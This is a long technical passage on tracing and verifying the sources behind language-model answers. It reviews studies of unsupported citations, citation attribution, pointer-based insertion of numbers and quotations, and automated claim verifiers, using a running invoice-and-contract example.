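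Later measurements of support come mostly from other fields, and they vary widely. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results for medical questions. Of the 12,175 statements that could be compared with a cited page, 52.9% lacked support. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kevin Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported even with web search. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites Xu and colleagues (2026), who found that about 11% of 98,020 claims were unsupported. These studies differ in the products they tested, the questions they used and how they judged support. The medical study used a program called HallOumi, and a stricter or looser verifier would have given a different number. Together, the figures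 suggest that the problem is common, but the 52.9% shouldn't be taken as a rate for chatbots in general.

### Citing a source that played no part

A model can also answer from memory and then cite a real source that supports the claim. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test for this directly in *Cited but Unused*. They take a question where some value, usually a date, appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, change that value throughout the passages, including the titles, and ask again. The model has used the passages if it now gives the false value, and its memory if it repeats the original.

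On 800 questions per model, the models relied on memory for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims whose source the test could determine. The lowest rate came from the smallest model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, and the highest from Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen family the rate rose with size, presumably because larger models remember more. The rate also depended on how far Abbas and colleagues moved the false dates from the true ones. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model relied on memory for 8.5% of claims when the dates moved by 2 to 5 years, and for 17.6% when they moved by 120 to 200 years. The four larger models attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as to their other claims.

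In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model did better: it gave both the date in the passage and the date from its own memory, and flagged that the source looked wrong. An application should show that warning to the user, because a reviewer needs to know about the conflict.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested whether a few matching words could change which source a model cites. Their model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead. The citation moved for about one claim in seven on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, one in eleven on another, and one in 34 on questions based on web pages. Three models trained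 further with rewards for correct answers did no better. The test measures how easily matching words attract a citation, so its rates aren't directly comparable with those of Abbas and colleagues.

Abbas and colleagues argue that a verifier can't detect when a model cites a source it didn't use, because the model picks a passage that agrees with what it wrote, and that passage will pass a check for support. This is right for ordinary use, but their experiment doesn't cleanly demonstrate it. After they changed the dates, the passages contradicted the claims the model made from memory, so the verifier should have detected the mismatch. It performed no better than chance. Missing such plain contradictions is a weakness of that verifier and a reason for caution about automatic checks of support in general.

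They also tried to detect claims that came from the model's memory by measuring how much its probabilities changed when they removed the passages. On average, this method ranked a claim from memory above a claim from the passages 79% of the time. But at best 45% of the flagged claims came from memory, so flagging them would have mislabelled more citations than it corrected. The method detects that the model already had an answer in memory, but the model may still have taken that answer from the passage.

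How much an unused source matters depends on what the record is for. For someone who only wants to know whether the late fee applies after 30 days, it doesn't matter whether the model used clause 8.2, because they can read the clause themselves. But if the contract changes to 45 days, a model that never used the clause will keep writing 30, and readers of the record will wrongly conclude that the clause determined the answer. The record should therefore have separate fields for "supplied to the model", "cited by the model" and "supports the claim". The runtime can log the first two with certainty. The record should not list a source as used by the model unless someone has tested this.

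### Finding the passage afterwards with BLIP

An application that kept no record of where a claim came from can still look for the source later. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods into those that embed a marker beforehand and those that infer the source from the finished output. Markers require changes to the data or the model, but they give more certain answers than inference, which works with existing systems and usually gives only probable results.

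*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents BLIP, an inference method that looks for a small part of the input that is guaranteed to make the same model give the same answer. One application is a database of police use-of-force records, where journalists extract officers' names from more than 3,500 cases and often have to check dozens of pages by hand.

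Suppose the assistant has answered a question about late fees from a contract of 300 sentences. BLIP would proceed as follows.

1. It divides the contract into 20 blocks of 15 sentences and ranks them by how closely they match the question and answer.
2. It asks the question again with only the top block. If the answer changes, it adds the next block and asks again. If about eight blocks aren't enough, it switches to a binary search over the ranked list, which needs at most five calls for 20 blocks.
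3. Once the answer matches, it starts deleting sentences from the end of the remaining text, first one, then two, then four, and so on, asking the question after each deletion. When a deletion changes the answer, it restores those sentences and starts again with one.
4. It repeats this until removing any single remaining sentence would change the answer.

If the top block is enough and the answer depends only on its eighth sentence, the whole process takes ten model calls. Deleting sentences one at a time from the full contract would take about 300. Most of the ten calls also contain very little text, and providers charge less for text repeated from the previous call. On GPT-4o-mini, the method Lin and colleagues recommend cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question and took 4 to 10 seconds, not counting the ranking.

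Lin and colleagues tested BLIP on seven datasets. Five contain text, with 500 questions each about scientific papers, Wikipedia articles (two sets), legal contracts and medical research. The other two have 100 questions each about tables of films and restaurants. On the text datasets, BLIP returned between 3% and 12% of each document, and its passages reproduced the answer every time. When they instead asked GPT-4o which sentences its answer came from, the sentences it named reproduced the answer in 65% to 79% of cases. The 10% of the document most similar to the question reproduced the answer in 49% to 78% of cases.

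BLIP accepts a passage only after checking that it reproduces the answer, so its perfect score is to be expected. The tables are a fairer test because the right rows are known in advance. BLIP returned exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of questions. In a small study, eight people rated the usefulness of its passages at 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages found by similarity.

### Why reproducing an answer doesn't make it true

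Lin and colleagues acknowledge that if the model's answer is wrong, BLIP will find a passage that reproduces the wrong answer. They hope that a person reading the passage will notice the mistake, and often they will. For example, if a contract says 30 days and the model has read it as 14, the reviewer can see the clause itself.

BLIP works badly when the error comes from something the model overlooked. Suppose clause 8.2 originally set 14 days and an amendment on the last page raised it to 30. The model misses the amendment and answers 14. BLIP then deletes the amendment, because removing it doesn't change the answer, and returns the old clause. A reviewer who reads only that clause will approve the answer. BLIP can also return several passages, but each must reproduce the 14 days, so none will include the amendment. Returning five costs up to about 1.8 times as much as the original question.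 The count of 20 overdue invoices fails in a similar way. BLIP could return all 20 rows, but the other 123 were never in its input.

A correct answer can also come with a passage that doesn't support it. Lin and colleagues note that, when asked for a paper's publication year, BLIP might return a reference-list entry for a different paper from the same year. When asked for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, it might return only the 3. They recommend the method for looking things up, combining facts and simple counts, but warn against using it for averages or questions involving negation.

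Another difficulty is that the model may answer from memory. Abbas and colleagues asked their questions without the passages and still got the same value for between 10% and 60% of the claims that had come from the passages. Under BLIP's rules, if the model gives the same answer with no text, every sentence can be removed, and the empty result would at least be a clear warning. But if a passage does reproduce the answer, that shows only that the passage is enough to produce it now. The model may have relied on something else in the original run.

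### No source, no claim

If citations fail this often, an application could refuse to release any factual claim without a traceable source. *Position: The Data Provenance–Parametric Divide in Large Language Models*, a paper at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, argues for this rule. The model can draft any claim, but a separate component authorises a claim only if it comes with identifiers of evidence that entails it, meaning that the claim must be true if the evidence is. Otherwise the system abstains. The paper also proposes the Parametric Leakage Ratio to measure how many factual claims the system releases without such evidence. Its main reason for the rule is that models increasingly consume synthetic data, which makes their memory an unreliable guide to where a fact came from.

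Applied to the invoice reply, the rule would block the 14-day fee, which has no source, and the total of 14,800 euros, which the rows don't entail. It would also block the claim about reminders if the system requires proof that the tool ran. It would let through the 20 overdue invoices and the "chased" status, because the evidence for both is wrong. The rule also wouldn't fully provide the lineage the paper calls for, because a model can still answer from memory and then find a passage that entails the answer.

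The rule would also remove a lot of text. *Does the Citation Matter?* examined AI Overviews and found 4,996 factual statements with no citation and 6,440 with a citation that didn't support them. Together they make up two thirds of the 17,171 factual statements that were either uncited or could be scored. Some of them must be true, and others would stay if the system looked for a better source before removing them. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, ChatGPT's claims supported by uncited search results scored 3.33 for factuality, slightly below the 3.47 for claims supported by their own citations. To keep the claims supported by uncited results, the runtime only has to add the missing citation.

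Losing useful inferences is harder to accept. Suppose the assistant notices two invoices for the same customer, with the same amount and consecutive numbers, and suggests that one is a duplicate. No document states this and the two rows don't entail it, but the finance team would certainly want to know. The same is true of a prediction that a customer who has paid late four quarters in a row will probably do so again. Even "the contract sets no upper limit on the fee" is hard to source, because no single passage entails that something is absent, so the evidence has to be the entire contract.

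The paper limits its rule to factual settings, but that doesn't settle these cases, because "one of these is a duplicate" is a factual claim. A better version would allow an inference if the reply labels it as one and its record lists the facts behind it, each with a source. The finance team could then check the two invoices and decide. The strict rule makes more sense for a change to the ledger or a letter that charges a customer a fee, because an error there does more harm than a missing suggestion. When the source is available, the runtime can also insert the cited text itself, so the model can't misquote it.

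### How mature the practice is

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability in language model applications, including work on documentation and traceability. They found that researchers had argued for most mechanisms without measuring them, and that the field has no shared measures of accountability. They propose a layered architecture with provenance as one of its four layers, but it is also untested, and they present it only as a synthesis of the literature.

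Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from 71 works on tracing what agents do. Few of the systems combine detailed provenance with more than one use, such as verification, debugging or recovery from errors. None of the benchmarks in their catalogue tests the full chain from source to final output. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some, and 17 of the 71 had not been peer-reviewed. Still, a company buying a provenance system today can't compare products by how many wrong claims their records help people find.

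Ordinary logging is the most developed part, since recording retrievals and tool calls is routine software engineering. But the system descriptions Wang and colleagues reviewed didn't report any signing or other protection of the logs against later changes, so a reviewer has to trust whoever holds the log.

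## Inserting quotations and numbers by reference

A provenance record can link a total to the rows behind it, but the model can still swap two digits when it writes the total. In a stricter design, the model writes a pointer to a value stored by the runtime, and the runtime inserts that value into the answer, so the model never writes the number itself. The same method works for quotations and names.

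### From pointer to printed value

Suppose the invoice tool returns a count and a total along with its 20 rows. The process then runs as follows.

1. The runtime stores the result and gives each value an identifier, such as `q1.count` for 20 and `q1.total` for 18,400.
2. The model receives the values with their identifiers and writes a template: "`{{q1.count}}` invoices are overdue, totalling `{{q1.total}}` euros."
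3. The runtime replaces each pointer with the stored value.
4. If a pointer names nothing in the store, the runtime withholds the answer and returns the error to the model, which can try again.

The model can no longer write 14,800 for 18,400, because it writes pointers instead of digits. The runtime must also reject any digits outside the pointers, or the model can still type a number itself. *Grid-Mind* (2026) reports this kind of failure in an agent that assesses new connections to a power grid. Simulation programs are meant to compute all of the agent's results, but DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about capacity without running one. It gave "approximately 127 MW" for a connection point with a verified limit of 3.9 MW. A check of the finished text, together with rules that force the tool to run, left no detectable ungrounded numbers on the test prompts, though the paper doesn't claim a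 guarantee.

### Symbolic references

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen et al., 2023) tested this design with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models wrote biographies, obituaries and basketball reports from structured data, using pointers like those above. At most 4% of the texts in any setting contained a pointer that failed to resolve. In those cases the software printed "undefined", but a stricter application would block the text.

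Writing in pointers can make the answers worse. The biographies were about as good as ordinary ones, but the basketball reports generally resembled the human-written ones less. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers when it wrote normally and 21 when it used pointers without examples to follow. GPT-4's count fell from 30 to 28.

Three of the researchers checked the pointers in reports on 20 games and judged that 99.8% of GPT-3.5's and 99.5% of GPT-4's referred to the right field. Searching the finished text for matching values got only 35% and 46% right, presumably because a box score contains the same small numbers many times. Even at 99.5% accuracy, a report with 50 pointers would have about a 22% chance of containing a wrong one, if the errors are independent.

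A pointer also lets a reader hover over a number and see which field it came from. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to check four basketball reports each, two with this feature and two without. The researchers had put an error in some reports by redirecting one pointer to a field with a slightly different value. With the feature, people took 20% less time and felt 5% more confident in their answers, but they were no better at finding the errors.

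### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Inserted values can be awkward to read. For example, the World Bank's database gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, which has too many decimals for a sentence. The runtime can round the number when inserting it, or it can let the model type a rounded number and then check it.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) takes the second approach. The model types each number inside a tag that names a stored claim, and the program that displays the answer compares the typed number, v̂, with the stored one, v\*. A developer can choose among four rules for this comparison.

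- An exact match requires v̂ = v\*.
- A rounded match requires both numbers to be equal after rounding to a set number of decimals.
- An alias match allows a change of scale, so "18.4 thousand" matches 18,400.
- A tolerance match requires a word such as "about" and a difference of no more than max(δ, ρ|v\*|), where the developer sets δ and ρ.

With δ at zero and ρ at 5%, the allowed difference for the invoice total is 920 euros. "About 18,000" passes and "about 14,800" fails.

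The choice of rule can determine whether an error is caught. In Solatorio's opening example of a numeric error, a model gives the Philippines' growth as 6% when the official figure is 5.7%. If the developer allows rounding to whole numbers, that 6 counts as verified. The rule as written would also accept 6.4, because it rounds both numbers to 6 before comparing them. A developer should therefore also limit how many decimals the model may show.

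Solatorio proves that a number can't get the verified mark without a matching claim, which follows directly from how the check works. But failed and untagged numbers still appear in the answer. The invoice total of 14,800 would carry a warning if the model had tagged it. If the model hadn't, the total would carry no mark, and the reader would have to notice that the mark was missing. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models tagged a reasonable share of their numbers, but gives no figures and leaves the study of how readers react for future work.

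One advantage of typing the number over inserting it is that a wrong pointer can be detected. If the model should point to the total, 18,400 euros, but points to the count, 20, insertion produces "totalling 20 euros" and raises no error. With Proof-Carrying Numbers, the model types 18,400, which does not match the stored value of 20.

### Quotations copied from the source

Quotations are easier to protect than numbers because they need no rounding. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes an early method, used in a model called GopherCite. While GopherCite writes a quotation, its software blocks any word that wouldn't continue a passage in the source. Outside the quotation, the model can write anything. The method requires control over how the model picks each word.

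In *Deterministic Quoting*, Matthew Yeung and two colleagues at Invetech, which designs medical devices, divide documents into passages of about a paragraph and give each one a unique reference. The model writes a reference and a quotation. The runtime discards the model's quotation, looks up the reference and displays the stored passage in a blue box. If the reference doesn't exist, the quotation is invalid.

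They compared this with ordinary retrieval on 60 cases from a private dataset, using GPT-4. None of the text in the blue boxes was wrong, which the design ensures. Hallucinations in the surrounding text fell from 12% to 2%, while the share of quotations that were relevant barely changed, from 90% to 92%. If the percentages refer to the 60 cases, hallucinations fell from seven cases to one. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to establish that quoting improves the rest of the answer.

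Model providers now offer something similar. Willison, a software blogger, writes that Anthropic's citation feature handles the difficult parts of Deterministic Quoting for the developer. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Citations*, the software splits each document into sentences, the model cites them in a compact format, and the software turns those citations into quoted text with a location. Anthropic guarantees that each citation points to a valid place in the supplied documents.

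The words outside the quotation still come from the model. When a developer uses the feature to extract a payment term, the model writes the value and the software attaches the cited sentence. The model could write "14 days" next to a cited sentence that contains "30 days", so the runtime should check that the value appears in the quotation. Anthropic warns that the feature doesn't guarantee a value or a citation for every field, and that an instruction to return only structured data may remove most citations. The feature can't cite scanned documents without extractable text, which would rule out some paper invoices.

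The performance figures come from the companies involved. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) reported that recall was up to 15% better than with most systems developers had built themselves. The head of Endex, a customer that makes an agent for financial firms, said that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" had fallen from 10% to 0%. That figure combines two different problems, so readers cannot tell how much of the 10% was invented sources.

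An exact quotation can still mislead by leaving out an exception. Suppose clause 8.2 reads "A late fee applies after 30 days, unless the customer has disputed the invoice." GopherCite's rule allows a quotation that stops at "30 days". Quoting whole sentences prevents this, but in other clauses the exception may be in the next sentence. Quoting whole paragraphs includes more exceptions but gives the reader more text, and it still misses an amendment at the end of the contract.

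### Names from a fixed list

Names can also be inserted by reference if the model picks an entry from a fixed list and the runtime prints it. *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation* (Menxhiqi and Marinova, 2026) measured how well models keep to a list when only the prompt restricts them to it. The "tools" in the title are engineering programs, such as KiCad for designing circuit boards, not tool calls. The study used Online-CADCOM, a research website that recommends programs from a database of 82, and counted any name outside the database as an error, even if the program exists.

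Menxhiqi and Marinova tested three controls. The first added database records about relevant programs to the prompt. The second added the list of 82 program names and an instruction to recommend nothing else. The third required the answer in JSON, a standard format of named fields, with a name and an identifier for each program. They used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that were available in January 2026, then repeated the test with newer ones in February. Each model answered 144 questions under each combination of controls, for a total of 6,912 calls. The table shows the percentage of program names in the answers that were not on the list.

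| Controls | January average | February average | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 66.7 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 67.3 |
| Database records | 22.1 | 19.1 | 13.7 | 26.2 | 17.4 |
| Fixed list | 12.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 15.2 | 6.5 |
| JSON format | 75.4 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 82.6 | 77.3 |
| Records and list | 11.0 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 16.3 | 4.5 |
| All three | 6.8 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 5.9 |

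The list accounts for most of the improvement. In February, adding the other two controls reduced the average only from 8.2% to 7.5%. The records also contain program names, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of the records from that of the list.

The format alone made all six models worse. Menxhiqi and Marinova suggest that a required name field pushes the model to fill it, but they haven't tested a format that permits an empty field. Part of the increase may come from how they counted. In a check of 50 answers, their software missed 28 names, 27 of them in free text written with no controls. They correctly argue that these missed names make their overall improvement look smaller than it is, but they also make the format look more harmful than it is. The undercount probably doesn't explain the whole 25-point increase for GPT-5.2.

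No test combined the format with only the list or only the records, so it is unclear whether a list alone would undo the harm. When the list and records were both already present in February, adding the format helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made no significant difference to the other two models. Reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before answering, didn't help. With all three controls, their average error rate was 7.8% in both months.

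A low rate per name can still affect many answers. With all three controls in February, the share of answers containing at least one name from outside the list ranged from 32.6% for Gemini to 91.7% for Claude, which named 19 programs per answer on average. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 35% to 63%, which doesn't match these results.) Few of these names seem to be inventions. Menxhiqi checked the 197 most common ones across the whole study and found no made-up programs. Of their mentions, 59% were real programs missing from the database, 23% were near misses for listed programs and 18% were generic labels such as "Practical Tips". The study is therefore better evidence of whether models follow a list than of whether they invent things, and it covers one website with a list short enough to fit in a prompt. With a much longer list, the runtime would have to select part of it for each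 question, and the model couldn't recommend a program left out of the selection.

Menxhiqi and Marinova prefer instructions to filtering because a filter can run only on the full response and may require a new one. But with the instructions, about 7% of names were still not on the list, and a runtime lookup would have caught all of them. The format required an identifier for each program, but they never checked it against the database. Checking it and printing the stored name would have made each entry a reference to a database record.

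*Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent and Intra-Family Non-Monotonic on BFCL Multi-Turn* gives a small example of runtime enforcement for actual tool calls. Qwen3 models invented a tool name in 14 of 973 cases. When the runtime answered such calls with a structured "not found" message, the count fell to 0 of 945. The count was also zero for the one model tested with a message that didn't list the valid names.

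### Sums and ratios

If the invoice tool returns only the 20 rows, the store contains no total for the model to reference. The model can instead declare the calculation `sum(q1.rows.amount)`, and the runtime computes it and inserts 18,400. For the average invoice, the model declares the same sum divided by the number of rows, and the runtime inserts 920. The runtime accepts only formulas from a fixed set and only stored values as inputs, so the model can't insert a number of its own. Proof-Carrying Numbers doesn't yet cover calculated figures, though Solatorio proposes the same extension.

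Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested declared calculations on 200 school mathematics problems and 200 harder versions in which a large random number replaced one of the original numbers. On the ordinary problems, GPT-4 got 95% right whether it worked in words, declared its calculations or wrote a complete program. On the harder ones, it got 64% right in words, 75% with declared calculations and 79.5% with a program. In many of the remaining errors with declared calculations, the runtime correctly computed a formula that looked sensible but was wrong.

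A company can avoid some of these errors by writing the important formulas itself. If the finance team doesn't count disputed invoices as overdue, one function should contain that rule, and both the ledger tool and the assistant should use it. Ren's *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* goes much further and requires a formal proof. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, marks a conclusion as verified only if valid steps connect it to recorded tool results. Otherwise the system abstains. This rules out invalid reasoning, but it would be too elaborate for a task as simple as adding up 20 invoices.

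### The sentence around the value

A reference can resolve correctly and still appear in a false sentence, as when the model writes "Customers have paid `{{q1.total}}` euros" and `q1.total` is the amount overdue. The runtime can catch some of these mistakes by storing a unit with each value, so that a count can't appear before the word "euros". It can also insert a longer phrase, such as "18,400 euros overdue", which leaves the model less room to misdescribe the number. Neither measure prevents the model from wrongly adding that the total is "unusually low".

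Banning digits outside the pointers would block "a late fee applies after 14 days", because the contract was never in the store and the 14 therefore has no pointer. The ban would still allow "after two weeks". The runtime can also ban number words, but "most customers" and "costs have doubled" make numerical claims too, and a list of forbidden words will never be complete. The ban would also miss the claim that reminders were sent, because it contains no number.

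The surest way to control the wording is for a person to write it. Before language models, programs produced reports from hand-written templates. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note that such templates can strictly rule out hallucinations but take a lot of work and may sound robotic. A robotic tone matters little in a letter charging a customer a late fee, so the company can write the letter once, let the model choose when to propose it, and have the runtime fill in the amount and the date.

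## Checking claims before an answer is released

A company can write some messages in advance, such as a late-fee letter, but not every reply. When the model writes the reply, the runtime can hold back the draft and send its claims to a verifier, a program or second model that checks whether the evidence it receives supports each claim. The full process has four steps.

1. Split the draft into separate claims.
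2. Find evidence for each claim.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports it.
4. Release the claim, repair it, label it as doubtful or withhold it.

The claim that a late fee applies after 14 days should be easy to identify as false, because the contract specifies 30 days, but a mistake at any of the four steps can leave it undetected.

### Splitting the draft

A language model usually splits the answer into claims, and no formal rule defines where one claim ends and the next begins. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) leaves the boundary undefined and assumes a working splitter exists. A bad split can let a false claim pass the check. Suppose an answer wrongly says "the terms allow a late fee after 14 days", and the splitter turns this into "the terms allow a late fee" and "the period is 14 days". The first part is true. The second no longer mentions late fees,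 so a clause that gives customers 14 days to report damaged goods could support it. A splitter can also make a true sentence false by dropping a condition such as "unless the customer has disputed the invoice".

Checking a long text as a whole can miss errors that checking it in parts would catch. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested their company's checker, which splits a claim into parts and gives them separately to several models. In one test, 57 of 558 news summaries, most of them several sentences long, contained something the article didn't support. One of the models, reading each summary whole, caught 21 of the 57. The full checker caught 33, and the extra catches were mostly single wrong details, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. But the closer checking also led it to reject more supported claims. On claims from Wikipedia, it accepted only 71% of the supported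 ones, against 88% for the single model, often because it rejected a fair paraphrase or required a trivial detail to match.

### Finding the evidence

The easiest evidence to obtain is the material the model itself received. HaluGate, a detector from the open-source vLLM project for running language models, compares the answer with the tool results already in the conversation. In the invoice case, those results contain only ledger rows, with nothing about late fees. The verifier can flag the 14-day figure as unsupported, but it can't determine that the figure is wrong, and it would also flag the correct figure, 30 days.

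To refute the claim, the runtime has to search for the contract and find the clause that is in force. Because the verifier relies on the text it is given, a search that returns the original 14-day clause but misses the amendment will lead it to confirm the error.

Sending the whole contract avoids some of these misses but is slower. According to vLLM, HaluGate takes about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens of evidence (a token is a word or part of one) and about 365 milliseconds for 16,000.

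### Judging the claim and acting on it

A verifier can usually report that the evidence entails a claim, contradicts it, or leaves it open. A good verifier should find that 30 days contradicts 14 if it is given the right clause, and should leave the claim open if it is given only the ledger. An application that labels both results "unsupported" loses the distinction between a claim that needs correction and one that needs another search.

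When HaluGate flags a claim, it can log the problem, add a warning to the response's technical header, insert a warning into the text, or block the answer. vLLM's example configuration puts the warning in the header, so the reply still contains the 14-day figure. The finance team will see a warning only if somebody has programmed the application to read that header and display one.

Repair is more useful here, since the runtime has the clause and can insert "30 days" from it. For errors that a simple substitution can't fix, the runtime would have to prompt the model for a new version. That version can contain new errors, so the runtime must check it too and limit the number of rounds. Withholding only the fee sentence is also reasonable, because the finance team can still use the rest of the reply.

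Of the other four claims, a verifier that can add would catch the incorrect total of 14,800 euros. It would find no evidence for or against the claim about the reminders. It would pass the remaining two, as would any check against the tool's output.

### Trained classifiers and second language models

The standard test for verifiers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets in which people have marked whether a document supports a claim. It scores verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so random guessing would score 50%.

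An entailment classifier is a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. The newest versions, which their makers call decision models, return a fixed answer with a probability instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson report that in November 2026 the best published system on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, scored 79.5%, and the top five were within a point of each other. They measured 79.51% for their own combination of models, essentially the same score. Scores vary much more between kinds of text than between systems. The leading systems all get about 60% on answers to experts' questions and around 90% on chains of reasoning.

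The other common choice is to ask a general language model. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, on the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Both researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells claim verification but makes neither model. Astra scored 73.8% and Jev 73.3%, a difference too small to show which is better on a sample of this size. Jev cost about $0.05 per thousand claims and Astra cost $8.93.

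Jev and Astra scored similarly but made different mistakes. Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra. But Astra wrongly flagged about 27% of supported claims, compared with 18% for Jev, by our calculation from the published totals. Letting Astra reason for longer hardly changed its results, but the prompt instructed it not to write out any reasoning, so it might do better if allowed to.

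Using both models helps only slightly, because they tend to fail on the same claims. Both were wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, about three times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent. If the runtime flagged a claim whenever either model classified it as unsupported, 24 of the 198 unsupported claims would still pass, compared with 28 using Astra alone.

### Token-level detectors

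A token-level detector marks the words in an answer that the evidence doesn't support. If only the number in "a late fee applies after 14 days" is unsupported, the detector would ideally mark just the 14, so the runtime can locate what to repair.

HaluGate uses three small models in sequence. The first checks whether the user's request calls for facts. The second marks unsupported words in the answer. The third compares each marked passage with the evidence and removes the mark if the evidence supports the passage. The vLLM project measured a typical delay of 76 milliseconds, and 162 milliseconds in the slowest 1% of cases. Both are short compared with the several seconds a model may need to write its answer.

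HaluGate's accuracy is less impressive. vLLM reports that the second model alone has an F1 score of 59%, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right. The model misses nearly half of the unsupported words, and a third of its flags are wrong. The third model can only reduce the number of wrong flags, because it removes flags and never adds any. The full system therefore still misses nearly half of the unsupported words, at least with the same settings, so vLLM's promise that HaluGate "will catch it before your users do" is too strong.

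The first model is another weak point because it classifies the request without using the answer. HaluGate is built to skip writing tasks, and "Write a payment reminder to this customer" resembles one, even though the letter would state an amount and a fee.

### Rules compiled into logic

When the evidence is a set of rules, such as a contract, a program called a solver can check the claim by logic. Someone first translates the contract into a formula, for instance that a fee is allowed exactly when an invoice is more than 30 days overdue and the customer hasn't disputed it. The assistant's claim, that a fee is allowed whenever an invoice is more than 14 days overdue, becomes a second formula. The solver then looks for a case in which the two formulas disagree, and it reaches the same result every time. Here the claim fails because the formulas disagree about an undisputed invoice that is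 20 days overdue.

The translation into logic is much less certain than the solver. *FOL-Proof* (2026) notes that language models often mistranslate sentences into logic, and that some sentences have more than one correct translation. "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book. *interwhen* (2026) has a language model write a formal specification of a policy and then a checking program, with a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof rules out programming errors, but it will still succeed if the model misread 30 days as 14 when it wrote the specification. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) found significant gains from formal logic on objective policies, but errors in extracting the facts limited the benefit on subjective ones.

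AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells this approach as Automated Reasoning checks. AWS News Blog's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) reports the vendor's own figure, which is a maximum rather than an average. The figure also can't cover everything in an answer because, according to AWS's documentation, the checks ignore content unrelated to the policy. A policy about late fees would leave the invoice total and the reminders unchecked. Users also set a confidence threshold for translating ordinary language into logic, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, so the guarantee of the logical step depends on an estimate made during translation.

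| Kind of verifier | Accuracy | Speed or cost | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier (Jev) | 73.3% balanced accuracy | $0.05 per 1,000 claims | Do Rosario and Atef |
| Second language model (GPT-6 Astra) | 73.8% balanced accuracy | $8.93 per 1,000 claims | Do Rosario and Atef |
| Token-level detector (HaluGate) | 59% F1 before the final filter | 76 to 162 milliseconds | vLLM, its maker |
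| Logical rules (Automated Reasoning checks) | "Up to 99%" | No figure | AWS News Blog, the vendor |

The four figures in the accuracy column can't be ranked against each other, because each measure counts something different. In their study, Do Rosario and Atef didn't measure speed. vLLM reports that a GPT-4 judge takes 2 to 5 seconds, but GPT-4 is an old model and vLLM gives the figure to promote its own alternative.

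### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose an application produces 1,000 claims and 50 of them are false. A verifier with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% flags 40 of the false claims and 95 of the 950 true ones. The other 865 claims are released, and 10 of them are false. The share of false claims among those released is therefore about 1.2%, down from 5% without the verifier, but only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct.

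Current verifiers do worse than this on the public benchmark. The table shows the same calculation with measured rates, counting unsupported claims as if they were false.

| Verifier | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Claims flagged | False claims among them | False claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 80% | 10% | 135 | 40 | 10 |
| Single decision model, tested by Hobbs and Hinson | 67% | 11% | 137 | 33 | 17 |
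| GauntletScore | 77% | 18% | 211 | 39 | 11 |
| Jev | 77% | 18% | 211 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 27% | 296 | 43 | 7 |

Astra leaves the fewest errors, but someone then has to check 296 claims to find 43 that are wrong. The rows use different samples and averaging methods, so small differences between them mean little. False alarms could also be far less common in an application with short, clean evidence than in this benchmark.

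The likelihood that a flag is correct depends as much on the share of false claims as on the verifier. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were false, the example verifier would flag 240, and two thirds of those flags would be correct. If only 10 were false, it would flag 107, and only 8 of those flags would be correct. Improving the model therefore makes each flag less likely to be correct, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

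Recent models still make enough errors for checking to be worthwhile. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara that measures how often models add unsupported content when they summarise a document they are given. The rates for the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. If these rates count summaries with at least one unsupported statement, the rate per claim is lower, so the 5% in the example is a plausible order of magnitude.

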